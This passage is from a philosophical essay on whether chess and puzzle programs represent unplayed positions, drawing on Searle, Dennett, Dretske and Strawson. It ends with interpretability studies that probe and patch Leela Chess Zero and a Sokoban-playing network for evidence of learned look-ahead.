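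Rapaport discusses a simpler case, from Michael Rescorla, in which two computers run the same program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One uses base-10 numerals and the other uses base-13 numerals. When someone types in "115" and "20", both print "5". This is correct in base 10, but in base 13 the numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1. Rapaport replies that in the programming language Common Lisp, one setting determines how the computer reads numerals and another how it prints them. With both set to 13, the same code would give the right answer. So the difference between a base-10 machine and a base-13 machine can be physical, but it lies in the parts that connect the code with its users.

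Our program may have no such parts. Suppose it has only a keyboard and a screen, and each player types a digit from 1 to 9. Ann copies the moves onto a grid, while Ben keeps a list of numbers. The program might do exactly the same thing in both games, so if its arrays are about a grid when it plays Ann and about numbers when it plays Ben, the difference must come from Ann and Ben. That could be right, since the same thermometer measures a different room when we carry it next door. But then nobody could discover what the arrays were about by examining the program alone.

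A third player, Cara, plays Number Scrabble by drawing the magic square and crossing out numbers, because she finds lines easier to see than sums. The outward connections lead equally to a grid and to a set of numbers. But perhaps we no longer need to choose between them, because Cara is playing both games at once.

### What the program was written to do

Teleosemantics separates the games differently. If a programmer wrote the code to play noughts and crosses, place 7 stands for the top middle square, even on a day when only Ben is using the code. Millikan would say that Ben has found a new use for the code, but that its proper use is still to play noughts and crosses.

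A comparison from the online argument supports this idea. Two four-year-olds find a chess set and happen to make only legal moves until they get bored. Two adults try to play chess, but are so careless that a quarter of their moves are illegal. Only the adults are playing chess. One commenter said this is because the rules help cause the adults' moves. If the rules changed, the adults would play differently, but the children would carry on as before.

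We can apply the same test to the program. Suppose that diagonals no longer counted in noughts and crosses. Someone who had written the code for that game would delete two of the eight groups, while someone who had written it for Number Scrabble would leave them alone. This counterfactual separates the games, unlike the ones in Chalmers's reply, but it is about what the programmer would do to the program, not what the program would do with different input.

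History also can't determine what a program is about if the program has none. One commenter imagined a copy of Deep Blue that forms by chance in intergalactic space and starts to play itself, and called the result "zombie chess". Ludwig Wittgenstein had imagined something similar, a god who creates a copy of part of England in the wilderness for just two minutes. One of the people there does exactly what an English mathematician does while working out a sum. Wittgenstein asked whether we ought to say that this person is calculating, given that a different past and future might lead us to call the activity something else. Someone who says no will probably also deny that the accidental Deep Blue represents chess positions. The opposite view needs an account that doesn't rely on history.

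A program's training history can also fit both readings equally well. Suppose that, instead of being written by a programmer, a network learns to play by exchanging digits with thousands of people, half of them like Ann and half like Ben. A move that wins on Ann's grid also wins on Ben's list, so the training would always reward success at both games. On Shea's account, winning at noughts and crosses and winning at Number Scrabble would both be task functions of the network, and its correspondence with each game would help to explain its success. We could say that the network's states represent both games, or that they represent whatever the two have in common.

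### Settling for the structure

Perhaps, then, the arrays were only about what the games have in common. Egan's mathematical content is of this kind, and talk of noughts or numbers would belong to the gloss. *Computationalism* makes a compatible point about explanation in general, that what a system can do is, strictly, compute a mathematical function from inputs to outputs, although we often prefer to say that it "plays chess" or "understands English".

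This works better for games than it might seem to. If an unplayed position is an abstract arrangement, we have to decide when two arrangements count as the same. We took the chess position Q to be what all adequate codes for it share, whichever numbers they use for the pieces. By the same standard, a grid with noughts along the top and a list on which the opponent holds 2, 7 and 6 may present the same arrangement. The array would then refer to that arrangement, and there would be no further question about which game it came from.

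But one description can be true while the other is false. If Ben's opponent holds 2, 7 and 6, someone has three numbers that add up to 15, but there is no row of noughts, since nobody has drawn one. If the array represents only the structure the two games share, it can't be accurate about one game and inaccurate about the other. This hardly matters in a children's game, but it matters a great deal in Fodor's example, because a general using the war simulation would want to know whether a low score meant that soldiers would die. The structure alone doesn't determine whether the program represents the loss of a division or the loss of a rook.

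On another view, game pieces don't refer to anything. A knight has to look different from a bishop, but it is a knight because of how the rules let it move, and it doesn't stand for a horse or a soldier. The word "tree", by contrast, does refer to something, and the rules of grammar don't determine what. If chess and Go involve only roles defined by rules, like the knight's, then a program that has those roles right has everything that matters in the game, and it is a mistake to ask what else its symbols are about.

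The claim about knights is plausible, but it may not apply to a program's symbols. Although a wooden knight refers to nothing, the letter N in a newspaper's chess column refers to a knight. The 2 in Shannon's array seems more similar to the letter than to the wooden piece, at least when the program is keeping track of a wooden board.

The comparison with the wooden knight works much better if two programs play each other with no board. Nothing outside the computers shows where the pieces are, so the arrays seem to be the state of the game more than a description of it. Changing a number according to the rules *is* moving a piece. But this can be true only of the arrays for the current position, because when a program tries out B and a reply, it changes the numbers in the same way without moving a piece.

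## Does the program's representation mean something by itself, or only through its makers and users?

Suppose two chess programs play each other overnight and nobody ever looks at the games. Each program still builds arrays for positions that never arise in the game, scores them, and rejects moves because of the scores. If these arrays describe chess positions, it can't be because someone is interpreting them that way at the time.

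Philosophers distinguish *original* intentionality, which a system has by itself, from *derived* intentionality, which a thing has only because of how people designed or interpret it. A shopping list seems to have the derived kind, since the word "eggs" on it refers to eggs only because people use the word that way. The shopper's thought that there are no eggs left seems to be about eggs without anyone having to interpret it. The array for Q might have either kind of intentionality.

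### Following rules without knowing what the symbols mean

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to the characters passed in. Unknown to him, the people outside call some of the writing a story and some of it questions about the story, and they call the characters he hands out answers. With good enough rules, his answers would be indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he wouldn't understand a word. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand the story either, because it has nothing more than he has in the room.

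Someone in the room could also run Shannon's chess program by hand. A person who has never heard of chess receives a sheet with 64 numbers and follows rules for changing the numbers and scoring the results. One of the sheets they fill in is the array for Q. They score it 2, cross out B, and hand back the code for A without learning that a 3 stands for a bishop.

Some critics answered that the man is only part of a system that includes the rules and the scraps of paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle's reply is less decisive than it looks, because a person can carry out a process without knowing what it achieves. A person who had memorised Shannon's rules would find good chess moves without knowing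 that he was doing so.

Haugeland (1981) makes a related point in *Semantic engines* about formal systems, in which rules govern how tokens may move. Peg solitaire, like noughts and crosses, has a counterpart that looks quite different, in which the player moves 33 dominoes between two baskets. Haugeland says that chess, logic and mathematics are equally meaningless when considered only as formal systems, and that any interpretation is added from outside.

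The argument that a program's symbols have only the meaning people give them needs three premises:

1. A program consists of rules for changing symbols according to their form.
2. Rules of this kind are not enough to give the symbols a meaning.
3. Apart from people's intentions and interpretations, nothing else about the computer gives them one.

Searle's later version of the argument, in Scientific American (1989), begins with the first premise. *Searle*, a set of university lecture notes, supports the second by pointing out that one formal system can have infinitely many interpretations. But these two premises show only that a program by itself isn't enough for meaning, and a computer may also have cameras, a history and a job. Searle needs the third premise for his stronger claim that computers' apparent intentionality is "solely in the minds of those who program them and those who use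 them".

Look-ahead makes the third premise harder to defend. Searle mentions people who send in the input and people who interpret the output, but the array for Q is neither input nor output. No user sees it, and the programmer probably never thought of that position. A defender can answer that people gave meaning to the whole encoding when they decided that a 3 would stand for a bishop and each place in the sequence for a square. The content of every array would then follow from those decisions, just as a sentence in an encyclopedia can have meaning even if no living person has read it.

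This explains how content could be derived even though nobody has thought of it. But unlike the unread sentence, which has no effect on anything, the array for Q changes the program's move. The program uses the array to work out where B leads, and that use might contribute to the array's meaning. It probably can't supply all of the meaning, since the program for noughts and crosses uses its arrays in the same way when it plays Number Scrabble.

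People can't make a symbol system mean whatever they like. Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings such as "84−1×5=", which look like arithmetic but make no sense. It uses fifteen symbols, whose meanings can be exchanged in over a trillion ways. Under one of these exchanges, the string means 8 − 4 = 3 + 1, and the machine's other outputs also come out true. Someone who finds this reading can predict that the machine will follow "7401" with "×", because "7401" now means "9 − 6 =" and "×" means three. People choose to look for such a reading, but whether one exists depends on the machine. Similarly, reading Shannon's arrays as chess positions makes sense of the program's moves, and most other readings don't.

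A symbol can also have a meaning that the system using it doesn't know. The characters in Searle's room have meanings even though he doesn't know them. Searle anticipates this objection, and answers that when a computer prints "4", the symbol has no interpretation at all for the computer, so the computer isn't just missing information about what "4" means. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, thinks that a similar argument by Fred Dretske confuses having a meaning with knowing it. His example is a newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest. The chick has no idea that the eggs are future competitors for food, but removing competitors is still the purpose of its behavior.

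### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett objects mainly to the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He begins with a coin-testing device in an American vending machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a certain physical state and accepts the coin. Some worthless metal discs put it into the same state, and we call those cases mistakes because people built the device to detect quarters.

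Suppose someone moves the machine to Panama. The quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 were made from the same stock as American quarters, and standard machines couldn't tell them apart. In Panama, the quarter-balboa is the right coin and the American quarter is the wrong one, though nothing inside the machine has changed. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder picked the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, it is correct the first time it accepts one. Dennett thinks its first acceptance means nothing if the machine arrived by accident.

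Many philosophers would agree about the machine but say people are different. When Dennett proposed discussing the example, Jerry Fodor told him it was irrelevant because such artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett replied with a story about someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect the capsule they sleep in. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers, and make plans the sleeper couldn't have foreseen. It may cooperate with other robots, and one of them may persuade it to give up its original mission.

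The robot has to represent some dangers to avoid them, so many of the events it considers will never happen. The sleeper isn't awake to interpret these representations, and may never have imagined the dangers. But if nothing that people design can have original intentionality, the robot's plans have only the derived kind. Dennett then argues that people are in the same position. He borrows Richard Dawkins's description of animals as "survival machines" for their genes. If our brains exist because they helped genes to survive, our intentionality comes from natural selection, much as the robot's comes from its builder. A memorized shopping list would then have derived intentionality, as a written one does.

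One answer to Dennett is that "derived" has changed its meaning when he applies it to the content of human thoughts. The word "eggs" on a list gets its content from people who already have thoughts about eggs. Natural selection has no thoughts. Dennett calls it "Mother Nature" and speaks of what it "had in mind", but he also insists that the process contains no representation. If human thoughts got their content from such a process, they didn't get it from anyone else's thoughts, and that seems close to what people meant by original intentionality. This is a good reply to Dennett, but it doesn't show that artefacts can never have original content, because some process that shapes them might also lack the relevant thoughts.

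Searle's view doesn't depend on where brains came from, so Dennett's story about genes doesn't refute it. Searle thinks that brains produce intentionality through their physical and chemical powers, as plants produce sugar by photosynthesis. He accepts that an artificial machine with the same powers could think, and that Martians with a different chemistry might too. But he doesn't say which powers matter, so we can't use his account to decide whether a given machine has them. He also compares simulated thinking with a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't make anyone wet. The comparison works better for understanding than for aboutness, because a weather map doesn't make anyone wet either, but it is still about the rain.

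Dennett thinks the important difference between him and his opponents is that they believe there is always a fact about what a person's thought means. He describes a tribe that uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes, which is methane. If the tribe meets acetylene for the first time and calls it "glug", whether that is a mistake depends on whether the word means methane or any gas of the wider kind to which both belong. Dennett thinks that if nothing about the tribe's behaviour or circumstances decides between these meanings, no further fact does.

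### What changes with training

Dretske looked for such facts in learning. He distinguished functions that people assign to a thing from functions that a state acquires within an organism, and told Dennett that an artefact could *acquire* original intentionality, though it couldn't have it when it was first made. Many AI systems learn, unlike a vending machine.

In a hand-written program such as Shannon's, someone decides what each number will stand for. A trained network starts with internal settings that are more or less random. It produces a move or a prediction, another program scores the result, and a procedure makes small changes to the settings that should improve the score. After many such changes, some internal states may respond to useful features of a position, although no programmer chose those states or knows what they respond to.

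The case for treating training as selection is that these states persist because of their effects. If a state helped the network detect threats, and detecting threats improved its score, that helps explain why the network still has the state. We use much the same reasoning when we say the heart is for pumping blood and not for making a noise. For this argument to hold, training doesn't have to produce random variants and discard most of them, as natural selection does. Shea's theory, for example, counts learning from feedback as a source of functions.

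The obvious objection is that people chose the score. If engineers reward a network for winning at chess, any function its states acquire seems to come from the engineers' wish for a good player. People usually also decide when to stop training and which network to keep.

| System | What decides which changes last | Who chose the internal states? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | The programmer's judgement | The programmer |
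| Trained network | A score that people chose | Usually nobody |
| Animal brain | Survival, reproduction and learning | Nobody |

The objection is strong for the function of the whole network but weaker for its parts. A farmer who breeds hens to lay more eggs chooses which hens to keep, but it doesn't follow that a hen's sight of grain is about grain only because of the farmer. A critic can rightly reply that hens could see grain before anyone bred them, whereas the network had no useful states before training. But suppose the farmer started with creatures that couldn't see and selected them only for the number of eggs they laid. If the later hens found grain by sight, the farmer would have created the conditions for sight without deciding what any state of a hen's brain was about.

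The maker's intentions may not settle what something is for. Dennett imagines someone who tries to make a pocket watch and produces one that is useless as a watch but is a superb paperweight. Similarly, engineers who train a network to win may get a state that does something they never intended, such as recognising one opponent's habits. Their choice of score helps explain why the network has this state, but they did not decide that the state should represent those habits.

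Fodor objected to Dretske that nothing marks the end of learning as the moment when mistakes become possible. Many networks do have something like a marked end, when engineers stop changing the settings and begin to use the system. But this doesn't solve the problem, because a state that has reliably helped the network for most of its training can surely represent a threat wrongly the day before training ends.

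Selection also does not fully settle what a state means. Dennett describes nerve cells in fish and other animals that respond to patterns with a vertical line of symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that, before people built things like churches, such a pattern usually came from another animal facing the viewer. The cells' response could mean "symmetrical pattern" or "something is looking at you", and Dennett thinks only how the animal uses the response can favour one reading.

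A similar question could arise about a trained chess network. Suppose one of its states becomes active whenever the pieces are in a pattern that usually leads to checkmate three moves later. Training would keep the state because it helps the network to win, but that doesn't tell us whether the state represents the coming checkmate or only the pattern already on the board. To find out, we would have to examine how the rest of the network uses it.

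### A system without a history

If content depends on selection or design, a system that arose by chance should have none, at least at first. Strawson's *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)* describes five robots that help test this idea. Each can pick up, or learn to pick up, the blue cubes in a room full of coloured shapes, but they get the ability in different ways.

| How the robot arose | How it got the ability | What a historical theory could allow |
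|---|---|---|
| People built it | People programmed it | A function from its designers |
| People built it | A burst of radiation happened to program it | None for the accidental program at first |
| People built it | It learned | A function from learning |
| Cosmic accident | It had the ability from the start | None at first |
| Cosmic accident | It learned | A function once it has learned |

The robot that people programmed is physically identical to the one that had the same ability by accident, and the two would do the same thing in any room. A theorist who thinks that a state's history determines what it is about has to say that one robot has states about blue cubes and the other doesn't, even though no one could tell them apart by examining them. Strawson is happy to let people choose what to say about aboutness in these cases.

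The accidental chess computer from the online argument about Deep Blue raises the same difficulty for look-ahead. It would build an array for Q, score it and play A, just as the ordinary program does. Many people would naturally say that it had foreseen a bad position. A historical theorist must either deny this or say that we are only describing the machine as if someone had made it.

The denial is easier to accept if the machine seems to make a mistake. Suppose the accidental computer never removes the captured pawn after an *en passant* move. If a programmer had written the code to play chess, this would be a fault. But the accidental computer could equally be playing, without error, a slightly different game in which that move captures nothing. Nobody wrote the code for either game, and no training favoured either. If representation requires a difference between getting things right and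 getting them wrong, that difference seems to come from a machine's history rather than its present workings.

This defence works better for errors about the rules than for errors within a single run. If a stray electrical pulse changes one number in the array for Q, we can compare the result with what the same machine would have produced without the pulse. Under a theory that ignores history, the result could count as an error because it departs from how the machine normally works. But the accidental machine has no past, so "normally" would have to mean "in most conditions", and someone would have to say which conditions count.

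If people found the accidental computer and kept it because it won at chess, that history would give its routines a function, as happened with the vending machine that the Panamanian franchise holder selected. If the machine could learn from its own games, it might acquire a function without people's involvement. So historical theories rule out the machine representing Q on its first move, but not later. That still seems odd, because the machine's first search and its thousandth could be exactly the same.

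### Does content require consciousness?

On another view, neither the programmed computer nor the accidental one has genuine intentionality, because neither is conscious. Anderson (2012), in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, distinguishes *functional intentionality* from *phenomenal intentionality*. On a typical functional theory, a system believes something if one of its states carries the right information and plays the role of a belief. On a phenomenal theory, the system must also be conscious of what it believes, or at least be able to be. Terence Horgan and Uriah Kriegel, among others, defend phenomenal theories.

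Strawson's version is especially strict. He argues that being in an intentional state means being aware of something, and that awareness requires experience. On this view, a man in dreamless sleep has no states with mental content. He still believes that Mount Fuji exists, but only in the sense that he is disposed to think so when he wakes. Strawson counts understanding a sentence as an experience, distinct from any sounds or images that go with it. A chess player's conscious thought about Q could therefore have content, but the brain's unconscious processing of a rejected move could not.

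Strawson allows that unconscious things can be *about* something. A puddle that reflects Mount Fuji represents the mountain, and a robot's states can be about blue cubes. But in his usage nothing can represent what does not exist. He suggests that a thought about Father Christmas represents at least a type of idea. If we extend this to the chess program, the array for Q can't represent the event of the game reaching Q, though it might represent a type of position.

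An important argument for phenomenal intentionality is that our thoughts seem more definite than functional facts can make them. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. Their behaviour fits the translation "rabbit", but it also fits "undetached rabbit part", since the two are always present together. Yet when we think about a rabbit, we seem to know that we aren't thinking about its parts. According to this argument, if behaviour and function leave both possibilities open, consciousness must exclude one of them. Similarly, the array in the program for noughts and crosses could describe a row of noughts or three numbers that add up to 15, but Ann, who plays on a grid, knows she is thinking about a row.

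A functionalist can reply that Ann differs from the program in much more than consciousness. She can point to the row, draw it somewhere else, and say that it contains no numbers. The program can do none of these things. Her thought may be definite because it is connected to these abilities, and a robot that had them might have equally definite states. This reply works less well for rabbits and rabbit parts, because any ability we have that involves one also involves the other. Quine accepted that there was no fact about which translation was right, and Dennett says the same about "glug". That conclusion is hard to believe about one's own thoughts, but feeling certain what one means may not show what makes the thought definite.

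Anderson imagines a robot called Robby, which functions well but isn't conscious, mining a medicinal compound on another planet. When the compound's price falls, Robby's owner moves it to a different planet, where by luck the same internal states guide it to an industrial solvent. Robby still says that it has found the medicine, so the owner fits a three-dollar translator to its voice and another to its microphones. People now hear Robby say that it wants to extract the solvent, while its central system still produces sentences about the medicine. Robby's plans seem to be about the solvent if the translators are part of it, and about the medicine if they are separate devices. Anderson argues that a functional theory has no principled way to decide between the two.

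Anderson then imagines kidnapping a neighbour, Sally, and taking her to a planet where her senses mislead her. She believes she is growing flowers, but her movements extract the solvent. It would be outrageous to fit translators in her brain and claim that she now wants to mine the solvent. Anderson concludes that we must know whether a system matters morally before we can know what its states are about.

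A historical theory can avoid this conclusion. The owner chose Robby for the new job, so its states may have changed their meaning as the vending machine's did in Panama. The kidnapper also chose Sally for a job, but her thoughts about flowers already had a long history, which his plan doesn't change. Fodor later gave consciousness even less importance. In a 2002 email that Strawson quotes, he said a robot's thinking that it is raining need be no different from a person's, because his own thoughts were mostly not conscious either.

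Even if consciousness gives a thought its content, it may not give the thought a referent. Strawson describes two people who have the same experience of thinking about a statue. One has seen pictures of a real statue on Easter Island, and the other's experience comes from a freak brain disturbance. Only the first is thinking about that statue, and the difference is entirely due to what caused their experiences. A conscious player who imagines Q has no such causal link to the event of reaching it, so the player has no advantage over the program on this point.

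### Names in language models

A recent dispute about whether language models refer to people by name centers on causal links. On Kripke's causal-chain view of names, a speaker can refer to Einstein while knowing almost nothing about him. Wheeler's *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* reports Steffen Koch's argument that a model joins such chains through the text in its training data. Wheeler objects that training uses the text only as evidence about which words follow which, as someone might count the "and"s in books of philosophy. He thinks the model's names refer because its designers meant it to give true answers, just as a thermostat can display a true temperature without intending anything. Part of his evidence is weak, because it is ChatGPT's own description of how it works. Learning from statistical patterns also may not break the chain, since those patterns exist because people used the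 names to refer. But Wheeler agrees with Koch that the human origin of the text matters, and he denies that an accidental copy of a model would say anything true.

If either of them is right, a model could refer to Kasparov without having met him. It might still be unable to refer to an event that it considers and then avoids. Someone gave Kasparov his name, and later speakers could pass it on, but nobody has named the event of this game reaching Q, so the model has no name to inherit. At most, it could inherit the reference of some words, such as a player's name, and would have to combine them to describe something that no earlier speaker had mentioned. The designers' intention that the model give true answers doesn't identify the event either, because many different descriptions of what might happen could be true.

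## Do trained game-playing networks represent future moves that nobody programmed?

We can find the array for Q in a hand-written program by reading the code. This doesn't work for a trained network, whose settings are millions of numbers without labels. A network that plays chess well might look ahead, or it might only have learned many rules of thumb about the current position, such as that a knight attacking two pieces at once is often good. We may not be able to tell which from its moves alone, so researchers look inside the network for signs of moves that nobody has made yet.

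### Reading a network's activity and changing it

A network turns an input, such as a chess position, into an output, such as a probability for each legal move. It does this in steps called layers. Each layer has a long list of numbers, its *activations*, from which the network calculates the next layer's list.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. To find out whether a chess network's activations contain information about a later move, they run the network on thousands of positions for which they know that move. They train the probe to predict the move from the activations, then test it on positions that were not in its training data.

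A powerful enough probe could get a high score even from a bare copy of the board, because the current position and the rules of chess determine which later moves are best. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare the score with a baseline, such as the same probe's score on a network with random settings. If the probe does much better on the trained network, that network contains the information in a form that is easy to read.

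The network may still not use it. We can read a car's speed from its speedometer, but pushing the needle back doesn't slow the car. To find out whether the network uses something, we have to change it and see what happens.

In *activation patching*, researchers run the network on two slightly different positions. They then repeat the first run, replace part of its activity with the corresponding part from the second, and let the calculation continue. If the output changes a lot, that part carried information the output depended on. A related method, *ablation*, sets part of the activity to zero.

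Patching can miss information that several parts carry at once, because changing one leaves the others in place. We also can't tell what a part represents just because changing it has a large effect. A car stops if we cut its fuel line, but the fuel line doesn't represent the car's speed. The case for a representation is strongest when a probe can read something from a part of the network and changing that part affects the output in a way that fits what the probe read.

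### Leela's third move

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, applied both methods to Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine. Leela normally combines a network with a search that programmers wrote. They studied only the network, which receives one position and assigns a probability to every legal move after a single pass through 15 layers. A slightly smaller network of this kind has reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess without search.

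Nobody wrote a look-ahead routine for the network, but its developers trained it to match the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela. The training rewarded the network for matching those results, regardless of how it produced them.

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that rules of thumb would not solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line of play. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller network gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%. They also discarded it if Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%, since there is no reason to expect a network to represent a solution it misses. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each side's turn as one move, so h4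 is the landing square of the third move.

The researchers made a second version of each puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or by moving another piece. They chose changes that ruined the winning move in Leela's assessment but had little effect on the smaller network's output. Such a change should disrupt look-ahead while barely affecting a rule of thumb.

Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. They measured the effect in log odds, where a move with probability *p* has log odds

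$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, excluding the landing square of the first move and the altered square.

Jenner and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one square's activations to another's. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that single link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 links together. They describe the head as moving information "backward in time". The phrase refers to the order of the moves in the line, since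 the whole calculation takes place before anyone moves.

Given the first move's landing square, their probe correctly identified the third move's landing square in 92% of test puzzles. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the same kind of probe was right in 15%.

Another experiment counts against the idea that the activity on h4 records only a fact about the present board, such as h4 being a useful square for attacking the king. Some of Leela's heads link squares in the way a particular piece moves, and the researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move would put a rook on some square, they blocked what the rook heads carried from that square to any square except the one the rook came from. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces did little. So the network uses the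 activity on that square as it would if a rook were there, although the rook has not arrived. That comes close to the earlier condition for standing in for something absent, that a system uses a state as it would use contact with the thing.

The evidence for look-ahead comes only from hard puzzles that Leela solves. The effects are weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. Within those limits, the agreement between the probe and the interventions is hard to explain by rules of thumb alone.

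### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) looked for moves further ahead in the same network. Probes could still identify the landing squares of the fifth and seventh moves, though much less accurately for the seventh. Patching the fifth move's square affected the output in most types of puzzle.

The results were different for the opponent's moves. Probes found information about the second and fourth moves, but patching their squares had no significant direct effect when those squares were distinct from the others in the line. The network may hold this information without using it, or use it in a way that patching one square can't detect. Jenner and colleagues had suggested another explanation for the second move. A player who doesn't see the opponent's best reply will think their own move is at least as good as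 if they had seen it. Patching could therefore remove a representation of the reply without making the network less likely to choose the winning move.

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares different lines. Cruz studied this with 609 puzzles and found that altering the squares that matter to one line often made the network choose the other, as we would expect if it had worked out both. This isn't conclusive, because the network's last step converts the scores for all legal moves into probabilities that add up to 1. Lowering one move's score therefore raises the probabilities of the others, whether or not the network has looked ahead along any of them.

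Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined how a newer Leela network arrives at its leading candidate moves. They divided its activity into *features*, recurring patterns that often have a recognisable meaning in chess, and identified the 100 that most affected each candidate move. On average, the sets for the two leading moves overlapped by only 7%, compared with 0.17% for random sets. So the network seems to evaluate each move largely separately and compare the results at the end. Comparing future lines of play would require this kind of separate calculation, but the separation doesn't by itself show that the network represents such lines.

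Lin and colleagues also traced a mistake in a position where White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. Black has a rook on f7, but a black knight on g7 blocks it from defending h7. The network has a feature for squares that an enemy rook defends along a row. This feature was correctly active on g7 and inactive on h7. When the researchers copied its activity to h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%.

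This intervention produces a clear misrepresentation. The altered activity fits a board on which the rook defends h7, and the rest of the network responds accordingly. The network's original mistake had a different cause. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Suppressing the feature that detects this pawn had nearly the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence. This explanation fits the interventions well, but it comes from a close study of one position.

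### When the network overrules its own look-ahead

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether a network that looks ahead successfully also plays the move it finds. They studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues, and applied its final, move-choosing stage to the activations at each earlier layer. This method, called the *logit lens*, gives the move the network would play if it skipped the remaining layers.

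In many puzzles, the network ranked the right move first at some middle layer but preferred another move by the final layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles* and collected 8,648 of them, using selection rules similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. In each puzzle, the network gave every later winning move a probability above 50% when given the position in which it arose, so it could find the rest of the solution.

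The middle layers play weakly, and some of their correct moves could be lucky, so the researchers repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square was again unusually important. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one forgotten puzzle, the network gave the correct move a probability of 5.8%, and cutting the single link in layer 12 reduced this to 1.0%.

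The network mostly played quiet moves instead, while 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers shift towards safe play, giving more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. When they adjusted the activations at layer 13 so that the opponent's threats counted for less, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

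This is good evidence that a learned preference for safety is a main cause of the failures, though the researchers don't describe in detail how the network implements that preference. It is probably useful in ordinary games, where most sacrifices are bad.

Forgotten puzzles are a problem for a simple theory of functional role, on which a state represents a mating line only when it leads the network to start that line. On this theory, the same sort of activity would represent the line in a solved puzzle and nothing in a forgotten one, even though the same squares matter in both, the same link connects them, and a probe can read the third move from both. More plausibly, the content depends on what such states do within the calculation and what they usually lead to.

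Shannon's program already gave us a reason to say this. The position worth 9 made no difference to the choice of A, but its array still described it. In Shannon's program, the rule for setting the 9 aside is part of the look-ahead, whereas in Leela something other than the look-ahead outweighs its result. The overruled state in Leela still has an effect, since the correct move would have had an even lower probability without it.

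A bad move is poor evidence that a program has misrepresented the future, because a program can represent the right continuation and still choose the wrong move afterwards, as Leela does in a forgotten puzzle. Cummins's chess machine, by contrast, went wrong because it built the wrong matrix.

Sandmann and colleagues also give a reason to call the final move an error by the network's own standard, not just a chess player's. They ran the search that supplies Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average, so training would have pushed the network towards that move if these positions had come up. If training is a kind of selection, the network's output departs from what training selected for. This standard applies to the move the network plays, but not directly to a representation of the third move, because training never scored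 such representations.

### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push against a wall can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. Its designers had given it no search routine and no separate model of what its moves would do, but it has a memory and runs its calculation three times before each move.

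Researchers trained probes to read two facts about each square of the grid: the direction from which the player will later step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player will push a box off it, if at all. To predict these for a square, a probe used only the 32 numbers at the corresponding place in the network's memory. It did far better than a probe that read the grid itself.

When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. These plans often had flaws, such as a missing arrow. Some changed while the network was running, and in one level a short route was replaced by a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved as the network kept calculating.

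The probes were trained only on moves the player went on to make. If a probe then reads off a route that the player never takes, the network may have dropped a plan or the probe may have misread the network, and more probing of the same kind can't settle which.

Interventions help answer this question. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one, and the player normally took the short route. They then changed the network's memory by adding the pattern that the probe associated with "never" at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the longer route. They counted a success only if the player solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they added patterns from random probes.

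| Layer changed | Player takes the longer route | With random patterns | Box takes the longer route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

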